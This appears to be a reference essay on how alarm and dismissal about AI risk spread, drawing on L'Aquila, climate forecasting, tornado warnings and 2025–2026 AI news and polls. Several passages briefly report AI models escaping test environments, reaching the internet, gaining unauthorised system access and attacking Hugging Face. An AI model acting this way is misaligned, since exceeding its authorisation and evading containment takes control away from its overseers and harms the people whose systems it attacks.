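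In this example, q depends on what the public will believe, not on what is true. The official might put the chance of real harm at 1 per cent but the chance that people will later believe in it at 10 per cent. If n is 30 and a is 1, the expected loss is 3 from reassurance and 0.9 from a warning. A history of alarm cascades would make a warning more attractive, since officials would have seen how quickly opinion can turn against those who sounded calm.

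In principle, people can also understate their worries to avoid seeming alarmist. A scientist might describe a danger mildly, in case the public never comes to believe in it. But a vague warning is often the safest thing to say. An adviser who thinks the danger from AI is negligible can say that "we must take the risks seriously" without offending anyone, as long as nobody asks what should be done. Such remarks make concern look more widespread than it is, though they may lead to little action.

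### Warnings and reassurances at L'Aquila

In the months before an earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009, the authorities punished a man for raising the alarm, and a court later punished experts and officials for reassuring people. Small tremors had shaken the area since October 2008. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur earthquake predictor, was measuring radon near the city because he believed rising levels of the gas could signal an earthquake. According to *L'Aquila Sentence* (Alexander, 2012), Giuliani told the civil protection authorities about his readings but did not tell the public. Word got out anyway, and the authorities campaigned against him and prepared to sue him for disturbing the peace.

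A week before the earthquake, after an earlier false alarm, the authorities obtained an injunction that stopped Giuliani from warning the public, according to Physics World. He also faced a criminal complaint for causing alarm. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that a judge eventually dropped the case on the grounds that nobody could call the danger "non-existent". None of this shows that his method worked, since geologists considered it unsound and a warning can be right by luck.

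On 31 March a commission of experts met in L'Aquila to assess the tremors. Rosen (2014) reports that a wiretap implicated the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. In a television interview recorded before the meeting began, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said scientists had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy.

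The earthquake came six days later and killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them would have gone outside that night if the experts had not reassured them. In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter, sentenced each to six years in prison and barred them permanently from public service. He also ordered them to pay about $10.2 million in costs and damages, according to Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists’ Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014).

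Higher courts later removed most of these penalties. An appeals court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The scientists' lawyers had argued that nobody had proved a link between the meeting and what residents did that night, and that their clients were not responsible for what De Bernardinis told the public. Italy's highest court confirmed in November 2015 that the six were innocent, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

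By then the first verdict had already affected how Italian experts spoke. In 2013 the authorities in Garfagnana, another earthquake zone, evacuated hospitals and care homes, but no major earthquake followed. The BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* reports that the head of the Civil Protection Department called such alarmism the "poisoned fruit" of the L'Aquila sentence. His spokeswoman said that if the risk was between zero and 40 per cent, scientists would now say 40. She blamed the trial more than the verdict. If she was right, the later acquittals may not have undone the effect, because years in court are a heavy burden even for people who are eventually cleared.

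These officials were describing other people's motives, and they gave no count of warnings before and after the trial. Others expected the prosecutions to silence people. Alexander predicted that fear of legal action would discourage warnings as well as predictions, and the seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that the threat of prosecution would discourage honest opinions. All of them could be right, because a scientist can decline to join the next commission, while an official who must decide whether to evacuate a hospital cannot stay silent.

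### Fear of crying wolf

Climate scientists appear to have faced stronger pressure against alarm than against reassurance. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past projections with what later happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Some other projections were about right and a few were too high, including the IPCC's first projection of warming, but on the whole the errors were on the low side.

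Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists are particularly afraid of predicting too much, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". If scientists had only wanted to avoid mistakes, they should have predicted too much about as often as too little.

In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. Late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating panic for ideological reasons, and even another government scientist compared the affair to Chicken Little. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases about it until it had a complete story to tell. A severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

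Some scientists said openly that such attacks had influenced what they published. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, thought that many of his colleagues expected climate change to be worse than IPCC reports projected. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of the reports, said that industry attacks on a scientist who wrote a chapter of the 1995 report had made others more cautious.

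Reputation is only part of Brysse and colleagues' explanation. They think scientists also value restraint for its own sake and demand stronger evidence for a dramatic claim than for a less dramatic one. In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The projection left out any future acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets because the available models could not predict it. Some scientists soon produced estimates as high as two metres. Several of those involved in the IPCC's decision said it was the best judgement possible at the time, and they may have sincerely believed that. Brysse and colleagues reviewed only a few kinds of projection, so their work supports a tendency among climate scientists but does not establish a rule for every field.

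Scientists may also hold back because they fear that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning, which would harm the public as well as the scientist. The best evidence for this effect comes from tornadoes. The economists Simmons and Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports. From 1986 to 2004, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

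Earlier researchers found little evidence of this effect, and it is unclear how it works. People disagree about what counts as a false alarm, and their impressions of how often warnings are false do not match the actual rate in their county. Yet the actual rate predicts how they respond. If residents don't know the rate, something other than a conscious loss of trust may explain part of the result.

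Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less readily, but then they miss more tornadoes and give shorter notice of others. Simmons still thought that reducing false alarms was worthwhile. Forecasters can check this against years of casualty figures, but someone deciding whether to warn of an AI catastrophe has no such record. Their worry that people will stop listening may be a sound reason to wait or a convenient excuse.

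### Audiences for a warning about AI

People who work on AI speak to several audiences, and each may punish different statements. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers, then exaggerates it to reporters who want a dramatic story. She may believe neither account. AI researchers could do the same, so we can infer little about their beliefs from a public remark unless we know whom it was meant to please.

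At a company that develops AI, the personal risk of giving a warning probably depends on how specific the warning is. If the company says it was founded to make AI safe, employees can talk about catastrophe in general terms without surprising anyone, and someone who laughs at the idea may lose standing. But a warning that a particular model should not be released threatens colleagues' work and the company's revenue, so an employee might talk freely about extinction and still hesitate to object to the next product.

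In academic departments, the norm of restraint that Brysse and colleagues describe should make dramatic warnings harmful to a researcher's reputation. Junior researchers depend on a few senior people for jobs and references, so one dismissive professor can influence them more than several worried colleagues. In a department or institute funded to study catastrophic risk, the same dependence would discourage doubt about that risk.

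Government officials often have more to fear from wrong reassurance than from a false alarm. When an approved drug kills people, their families know which official to blame, but patients who die waiting for a delayed drug may never learn that it could have saved them. But this depends on someone being clearly responsible. Where no official has to approve an AI system before its release, blame for a disaster would be spread among many people, while any official who proposed delaying a system would face immediate complaints from its developer.

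Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the risks to their business, and they can face lawsuits if they leave out an important one. A general warning to investors therefore helps protect them from such lawsuits. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his concern about the pace of AI development when the company went public. This shows that a company can talk about the danger and still attract investors. Investors would find a decision to stop training new models much harder to accept.

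As Kuran and Sunstein say, the press rewards alarm with attention. An independent critic may gain from a frightening quotation, but an executive who knows that customers, regulators and investors will read the article has more reason to sound measured.

Some people also enjoy defying general opinion, especially if it earns them admiration in a smaller group. Critics of AI companies can gain followers by sounding more alarmed than everyone else, and critics of "doomers" can do so by sounding less alarmed. Attacks from the other side may benefit these speakers.

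### What AI researchers say privately

Anonymous surveys can help show whether researchers hide their fears. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5 per cent. Concern was therefore common among researchers answering anonymously. But most of those invited did not reply, and the survey predates the far more capable systems of 2026. It also did not compare anonymous answers with what the same people said in public. A researcher who says 5 per cent in private and nothing in public may simply think the risk is too low to justify a warning.

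Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. He also denied that talk of catastrophe was a marketing stunt. If it were, people should sound more frightened in public than in private, and Coxon described the opposite.

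His account is first-hand, but he named nobody and gave no examples that others could check. Worried colleagues may have been more willing to confide in someone who shared their worries. After he resigned, he had less to fear from his former employers, but he still had an audience to please among people who already thought the companies reckless.

The next day a senior colleague agreed with him in public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. So at least one senior person could say this under his own name while still in his job. Hubinger's work is to study the danger, which probably makes such statements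 less risky for him than for someone who sells the company's products. His role would also make it unusually embarrassing for him to offer reassurance that turned out to be wrong.

Two months later Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Her sources said the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, so at least part of the fear was a response to evidence and not just to other people's fear.

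This supports Coxon's claim that people say more inside the companies than outside, but it doesn't show that they hide their fears from one another. According to Mills, they were arguing about those fears. The anonymity of her sources doesn't show that they feared looking alarmist either, because employees may be fired for revealing anything about unreleased models, whether frightening or reassuring.

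Mills's report also seems to conflict with part of Coxon's account. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, whereas Coxon said that many executives were privately afraid. They may have been talking about different executives, or executives may have told Coxon what they thought he wanted to hear. Some leaders also expressed concern publicly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew attention to his chief scientist's proposal to limit AI development across the industry. Any gap between executives' private and public views may therefore be more a matter of tone and urgency than of outright concealment.

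### People who may be hiding doubts

If concern for reputation makes some people hide their fear of AI, it should also make others hide their doubts about the danger. An employee of an AI safety organisation who came to think the danger negligible would question the purpose of their job and probably disagree with many friends. Kuran and Sunstein point out that when nearly everyone seems to believe in a danger, doubters have to justify themselves at length and believers don't. Some doubters therefore keep quiet, or even say they agree, to be left alone. The same could happen in a research group where most people worry about AI.

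There is much less direct testimony about hidden doubt about AI risk than about hidden fear of it. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed how much was at stake, so he evidently met colleagues who were less worried than he was, but he did not say they pretended otherwise. The insiders who told Mills the problem could be fixed may have disagreed with their colleagues openly.

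But hidden doubt is also harder to discover. A researcher who resigns in fear has a reason to announce it, and reporters have a reason to cover it, while one who stops believing in the danger may just quietly move to another team. Even if hidden doubt and hidden fear were equally common, people would hear far more about the fear, so it would come to mind more easily.

Paired surveys like those Kuran and Sunstein proposed would provide better evidence. They would ask the same employees about the danger once anonymously and once by name. Researchers would need to compare each person's two answers, because hidden fear and hidden doubt could cancel out in the averages.

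## Two waves of dismissal: August 2025 and September 2026

Private beliefs about AI are hard to study, but public statements and polls are dated, so we can check who spoke first and whether anyone followed. In August 2025, many people in Washington concluded from a disappointing product launch that AI progress was stalling. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and some of his allies in the technology industry dismissed a surge of warnings as a hoax or a coordinated scare.

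Neither episode visibly calmed the American public. The first mainly influenced commentators and people who work on policy. In the second, the best-known dismissers repeated views they already held, and most Republicans still told pollsters that AI was developing too fast.

### What GPT-5 showed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and the launch went badly. *Sam Altman Says the GPT-5 Haters Got It All Wrong* (2025) reports that the livestream had glitches and that some of its charts had obviously wrong numbers. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that users disliked the model's colder manner so much that OpenAI brought back an older model. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* adds that OpenAI set tight limits on use, and that the router, which chooses the version of GPT-5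 that answers a question, was broken. Some people may therefore have judged the model by its weaker versions.

All this was evidence about the launch, and the evidence about the model's abilities was mixed. On two sets of visual puzzles, GPT-5 scored 65.7 and 9.9 per cent, while a version of the rival model Grok 4 scored 66.7 and 16 per cent, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But by that measure, Transformer reported, GPT-5 was exactly where the rapid trend of earlier models predicted. METR had also just warned that such tests may overstate the abilities of AI systems, which often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use without changing it.

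GPT-5 was only modestly better than o3, a model OpenAI had released in April, but far better than the original GPT-4. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quotes a researcher who called it a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". The name had raised those expectations because people remembered the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had made earlier leaps by training much larger models, but GPT-5 was not significantly larger, so it was a poor test of whether making models larger would keep improving them.

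### From a weak launch to a claim about danger

Some commentators drew much bigger conclusions. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called GPT-5 the "central icon" of the attempt to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by building ever larger models, and said the attempt had failed. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the world might be in the "best case scenario for AI". He said that the leading models were performing about equally well and that predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI itself.

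Inferring a small danger from a weak launch takes several steps. Suppose someone thought, before the launch, that AI progress was equally likely to stay fast or to stall, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 12 per cent if it stayed fast and 4 per cent if it stalled. Their overall estimate would be 8 per cent. If a release as modest as GPT-5 was twice as likely in a stall, the launch would lower their chance of fast progress from 50 to 33 per cent, and their overall estimate of catastrophe from 8 to 6.7 per cent. That correction is reasonable, but it would change their actions only if their threshold for acting lay between those two estimates.

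Slow progress need not be reassuring. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, a Bloomberg Government columnist no longer believed that OpenAI was close to AGI, but found it even more alarming to think that it might be. The columnist argued that a company that could not manage a product launch could not be trusted with a far more powerful technology.

### How the claim reached Washington

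The fullest account of how the claim spread comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. He quotes Dave Kasten, who said that people in Washington kept asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Many of them barely used AI. They seem to have assumed GPT-5 had failed because everyone around them did, just as Entin assumed the waste dump was dangerous.

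Some press coverage weakened the opposing evidence. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall" and quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas such as AGI. It left out his next sentence, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. Brundage had meant the first sentence as a polite preamble. The newspaper later added the second, but many people had probably read the shorter version by then.

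Mowshowitz compared the episode with the opposite reaction to r1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Many Americans concluded from r1 that China had caught up. He considered it a good model but well behind the best, and thought people overrated it because its app went viral, a misleading figure made it look very cheap, and stories about Chinese momentum were already circulating. If he is right, much the same audience exaggerated AI progress in January and underestimated it in August. Investors reacted strongly to r1 but ignored the supposed failure of GPT-5.

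The August episode has several features of an informational cascade, but there is little sign of a reputational one. Dissenters spoke up within days under their own names, and none of them described being penalized for it. Dean Ball, who had just left his White House job, wrote that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Kasten himself did not think GPT-5 was a failure. However, most of what is known about how the claim spread comes from people who were trying to stop it, and they may have noticed mainly the most careless versions.

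Sacks and his colleagues probably weren't following anyone. The launch of GPT-5 gave them a new argument for a policy they had already chosen. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had switched its attention to selling American chips and models around the world, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the administration had announced those priorities months before the launch.

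The claim that progress was stalling turned out to be wrong. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll released in March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That summer OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of a secure testing space, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people store code. Someone who became less worried in August 2025 because progress looked slow should have been as worried as before by then.

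Fast progress does not prove the most pessimistic forecasts, though. Someone could have expected every advance of 2026 and still thought that people would keep control of AI. The attack on Hugging Face is more direct evidence of danger, because AI systems did harm that their developers had not authorised, but it was very far from a permanent loss of control.

### A week of warnings

The second episode began as a wave of alarm. On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who described his colleagues' private fears, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X. He was 27 and said he was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc, he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though not fake, and said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

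MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Many of those people may have scrolled past or disagreed. The audience was prepared for such a message because OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies had paused some evaluations.

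Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the company that makes Grok, supported him that weekend.

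By Monday the warnings came from a much wider range of sources. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) lists a code of conduct from Microsoft, an appeal from the United Nations human rights chief, and plans for a Security Council meeting and a gathering of AI companies hosted by King Charles III. It also says Amodei had "opened the floodgates".

This was quite possibly an alarm cascade. The published accounts mention no new failure of an AI system between 8 and 14 September, but more people spoke out that week, and each could see who had spoken before. Joining in also became less risky. An executive who called for a slowdown on 7 September would have stood out, but a week later several rivals had done the same.

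But the speakers weren't simply copying one another. Amodei named the evidence he relied on, and people who run AI companies see test results that outsiders do not. Microsoft can hardly have planned and written its code in six days, so the warnings affected at most when it published the code. The sudden wave also resembles the end of a long calm in Caplin and Leahy's model, in which people privately accumulate bad news until a few act and the rest follow.

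Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all worked at the same company and knew of the same incidents, so their agreement is still weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be. The speakers also had different dangers in mind. China's minister of state security issued a warning that Sunday too, but he was worried that foreign powers would use AI to threaten social order. Counting him among those who feared human extinction would overstate the agreement.

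### Trump and the "hoax"

The first prominent replies came within days. Sacks and the other hosts of the podcast *All-In* suggested that the uproar was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI, as Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Sacks had earlier attributed alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". In August 2025 he had argued that the danger was overhyped because progress was levelling off. A year later he could no longer make that argument, but he was just as dismissive. His dismissal evidently did not depend on GPT-5, though he may have had other good reasons for it.

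On Monday 14 September Trump published six posts on the subject. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", compared it to the investigation of his links to Russia and to warnings about climate change, and described opponents of AI as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". That day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage at an event run by the *All-In* hosts. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". The two men agreed that people were too alarmed.

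Neither Trump nor Huang is reported to have offered new evidence about AI systems. Both were responding to other people's alarm, and their remarks probably made that alarm riskier to express. A Republican who repeated Amodei's warning on 15 September would have been siding with people the president had just called traitors. Trump also added AI to his list of hoaxes, so his supporters could fit it into a familiar argument and take a position without studying it. A worried executive in Huang's audience would have had similar reasons to keep quiet. But no one has documented a Republican politician or an executive who dropped a warning for this reason.

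Trump's own view predated that week, as he had opposed regulating AI since he returned to office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight. But he implicitly accepted that AI posed some danger. In the same posts he said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

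His tone then changed. On 4 October, according to the *Washington Examiner*, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

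So Trump's language moved further than his policy. New evidence might explain the change, since a president receives briefings that the public does not. Politics might explain it too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in late September, weeks before the midterm elections, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. It is hard to tell from a politician's public statements whether he has changed his mind or is responding to polls.

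### Polls before and after

If dismissal had spread widely, polls taken after each episode should show less concern than earlier polls that asked the same question. Three pollsters each repeated a question before and after GPT-5, and one of them asked it again in September 2026. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* and Quinnipiac University Poll's September release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

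| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | GPT-5 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | GPT-5 |
| Bentley University and Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) | GPT-5 |
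| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Coxon's thread and Trump's posts |

Concern did not fall after GPT-5 on any of the three questions, and on two of them it rose considerably. These polls could have missed a dip that lasted only a few weeks. Their questions were also about AI in general, so a person could have thought progress was stalling and still expected AI to do harm. But the polls rule out a large and lasting wave of reassurance. The biggest change in Pew's figures came much earlier, when the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT introduced millions of people to the technology.

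The last row of the table is as hard to explain by contagious alarm as by contagious dismissal. The two Quinnipiac polls came before and after one of the most intense weeks of warnings about AI so far, and the answers barely changed. Quinnipiac questioned 1,397 people in March, and with samples of that size a difference of two points can easily arise by chance. Two polls by other organisations also gave similar results. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Pew finding from before the summer that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, found 64 per cent thought so in late September.

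Worry about extinction may have changed more than opinion about AI's effect on daily life. In September, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. In April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 people about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race, 46 per cent were concerned. The 27-point difference does not measure change, because people can more easily agree that AI could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race.

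The September warnings may also have made people think about a danger they already believed in. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from late May and early June in which 27 per cent of voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. An availability cascade could greatly raise the second figure without changing the first. None of the September polls described here included Jain's question about important issues.

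*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one, which shows that the result does not depend on how pollsters word the question. The comparison cannot show how the events of September affected those views, because four of the surveys took place before September and the fifth, in October, asked a different question.

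Distrust may help explain why the warnings had so little effect on the answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question. In the same September poll, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust Amodei and Altman may not have been reassured by them before, and may not have learned much from their warnings.

### Whether dismissal moved one party

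National averages can hide opposite movements in two groups. Pew's surveys show a large change by party, but most of it happened before either episode. *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (Tech Brew, 2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, two months before GPT-5, the parties were level, with 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats more concerned than excited. Roser reports that by June 2026 the figures were 49 per cent for Republicans and 56 per cent for Democrats.

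Since the national figure in 2023 was 52 per cent, a 15-point gap between the parties implies that roughly 60 per cent of Republicans and 45 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited that year. Republican concern then fell by about 10 points before GPT-5 existed and hardly changed in the following year. If dismissal has shifted opinion in one camp of the American public, it more likely did so during this slow decline than in either of the two dramatic episodes.

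The partisan gap over extinction opened differently, because liberals became more worried while conservatives barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov probably asked the question before Trump's posts, so the posts cannot easily explain the gap.

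The parties were far apart after Trump's posts. Between 18 and 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A week later, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. These gaps of 24 and 22 points do not show that Trump tripled the 7-point gap Pew found in June, because the questions differ and conservatives and liberals were probably 17 points apart on extinction before he posted.

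The AP-NORC figure also shows the limits of Trump's influence. Ten days or more after he called the danger a hoax, a majority of his party still thought AI was moving too fast. Labow notes that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Republicans could hold these views and still regard extinction as fanciful, so Trump may have persuaded many of them on that narrower point. A poll that repeated a question about extinction and reported the answers by party would have shown whether he did.

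### Local cascades

Kuran and Sunstein allowed for local cascades, in which a belief spreads within one group but not beyond it. The August 2025 wave in Washington is a better example than the September 2026 one. The group was small, few of its members had tested the model themselves, and they reached a shared conclusion within about a week, while concern among the wider public did not fall. Their conclusion was also as fragile as the theory predicts. Daniel Eth, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, thought the story could change from "AI is hitting a wall" to "OpenAI has lost its lead" as soon as another company released a better model.

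Republicans in September 2026 fit the idea of a local cascade less well, because a complete cascade towards dismissal should have left most of them unconcerned, which was not the case. The cascade may have been confined to a smaller circle of technology investors, podcast hosts and officials who already trusted one another. The alarm may have been partly local too. Over three years, liberals became much more worried about extinction while conservatives did not, although both could read about the same incidents.

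The changes by party are hard to explain by culture alone, as Kahan and Slovic might want to. Republicans were the more worried party in 2023 and the less worried one in 2026, and their basic values are unlikely to have changed that quickly. More plausibly, people took their cue from whoever held power. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats had become less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Since a Republican administration would be doing the regulating, that answer may reflect opinions of Trump more than opinions of AI. The parties also divided over AI companies. Republicans and Democrats held roughly the same opinion of them in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026), but by May 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

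Still, the gap between the parties could have widened without anyone changing their mind about AI. Suppose half of 100 Republicans and half of 100 Democrats are worried. If ten worried Republicans become Democrats over some other issue, the worried share falls to 44 per cent among Republicans and rises to 55 per cent among Democrats. Most polls question new people each time, so their results don't show whether people changed parties or changed their minds about AI. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly to find out.

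People may also answer out of party loyalty. A Republican who privately worried about AI might have told YouGov that the risks were not very serious because Trump had just called them a hoax, and a Democrat with few worries might have called them very serious for the same reason. Both would be falsifying their beliefs in Kuran and Sunstein's sense, but the poll would count their answers as sincere.

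## How to tell reasoned scepticism from herding

A survey that revealed exactly who had copied their opinion of AI from whom would show how much weight to give the number of people on each side, but not whether AI is dangerous. Yet people on both sides often argue that their opponents' view spread by cascade and is therefore false.

### From the origin of a belief to its truth

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

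1. Many people hold a certain view.
2. Most of them adopted it because others held it, because they feared disapproval, or because they had heard it so often that examples came easily to mind.
3. People who adopt a view in this way have not checked it.
4. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the view is true.
5. So the view is false.

The first step is usually easy to establish. The second needs evidence about who influenced whom, and that evidence is often limited. The third is mostly right, though a few people in the chain may have looked into the matter, as Ames perhaps did with the waste dump. The fourth follows from the first three.

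The fifth does not follow, because losing a reason to believe something is different from gaining a reason to disbelieve it. Suppose someone thinks a danger is 10 per cent likely, then raises this to 30 per cent because dozens of experts are worried. If that person learns that the experts were all repeating one colleague, the estimate should fall to a little over 10 per cent, not to zero. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it.

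The argument also proves too much. Kuran and Sunstein allowed that two groups could undergo opposite cascades at the same time. If one group came to believe by cascade that AI could cause human extinction, and another came to believe by cascade that it could not, the argument would show that both were wrong, although one must be right.

In the economists' model, a cascade can be good evidence. When everyone in the evenly balanced group is repeating a warning, the danger is real 84.5 per cent of the time. An alarm cascade in the cautious group is probably false, but it still raises the probability of danger to 20.6 per cent, about twice what it was before anyone spoke. The silence of the demanding group leaves the probability at exactly 10 per cent. The crowd's opinion does not make the opposite opinion more likely to be true in any of these cases.

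A weaker version of the argument is that beliefs spread by cascade are usually false, so this one probably is too. That could be a reasonable inference, but it depends on how often such beliefs turn out to be false. Kuran and Sunstein hand-picked their scares, so their examples can't be used to estimate that rate. Someone would have to collect cascades without knowing in advance which beliefs were true.

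So a cascade is a reason to look at the arguments instead of how many people hold a view. Most people cannot judge the technical arguments about AI but still have to decide whose opinion deserves weight. The six tests below are meant to help them decide. They are this reference's own synthesis, not an established scale, and they apply to alarm as much as to scepticism. They concern how closely people's opinions depend on evidence, so a view can be true even if it fails all six.

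### Independent sources

Fifty commentators who agree are impressive only if they did not all make the same mistake. Suppose n people estimate a risk, their errors are typically about the same size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and if it is 1, they all make the same error. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent estimates:

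n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n, and a correlation of ρ between each pair of errors multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, 50 commentators count as about 3.2 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.05 they count as about 14.5. Adding more commentators soon stops helping, because their independent equivalent can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, even a thousand count as only 3.3.

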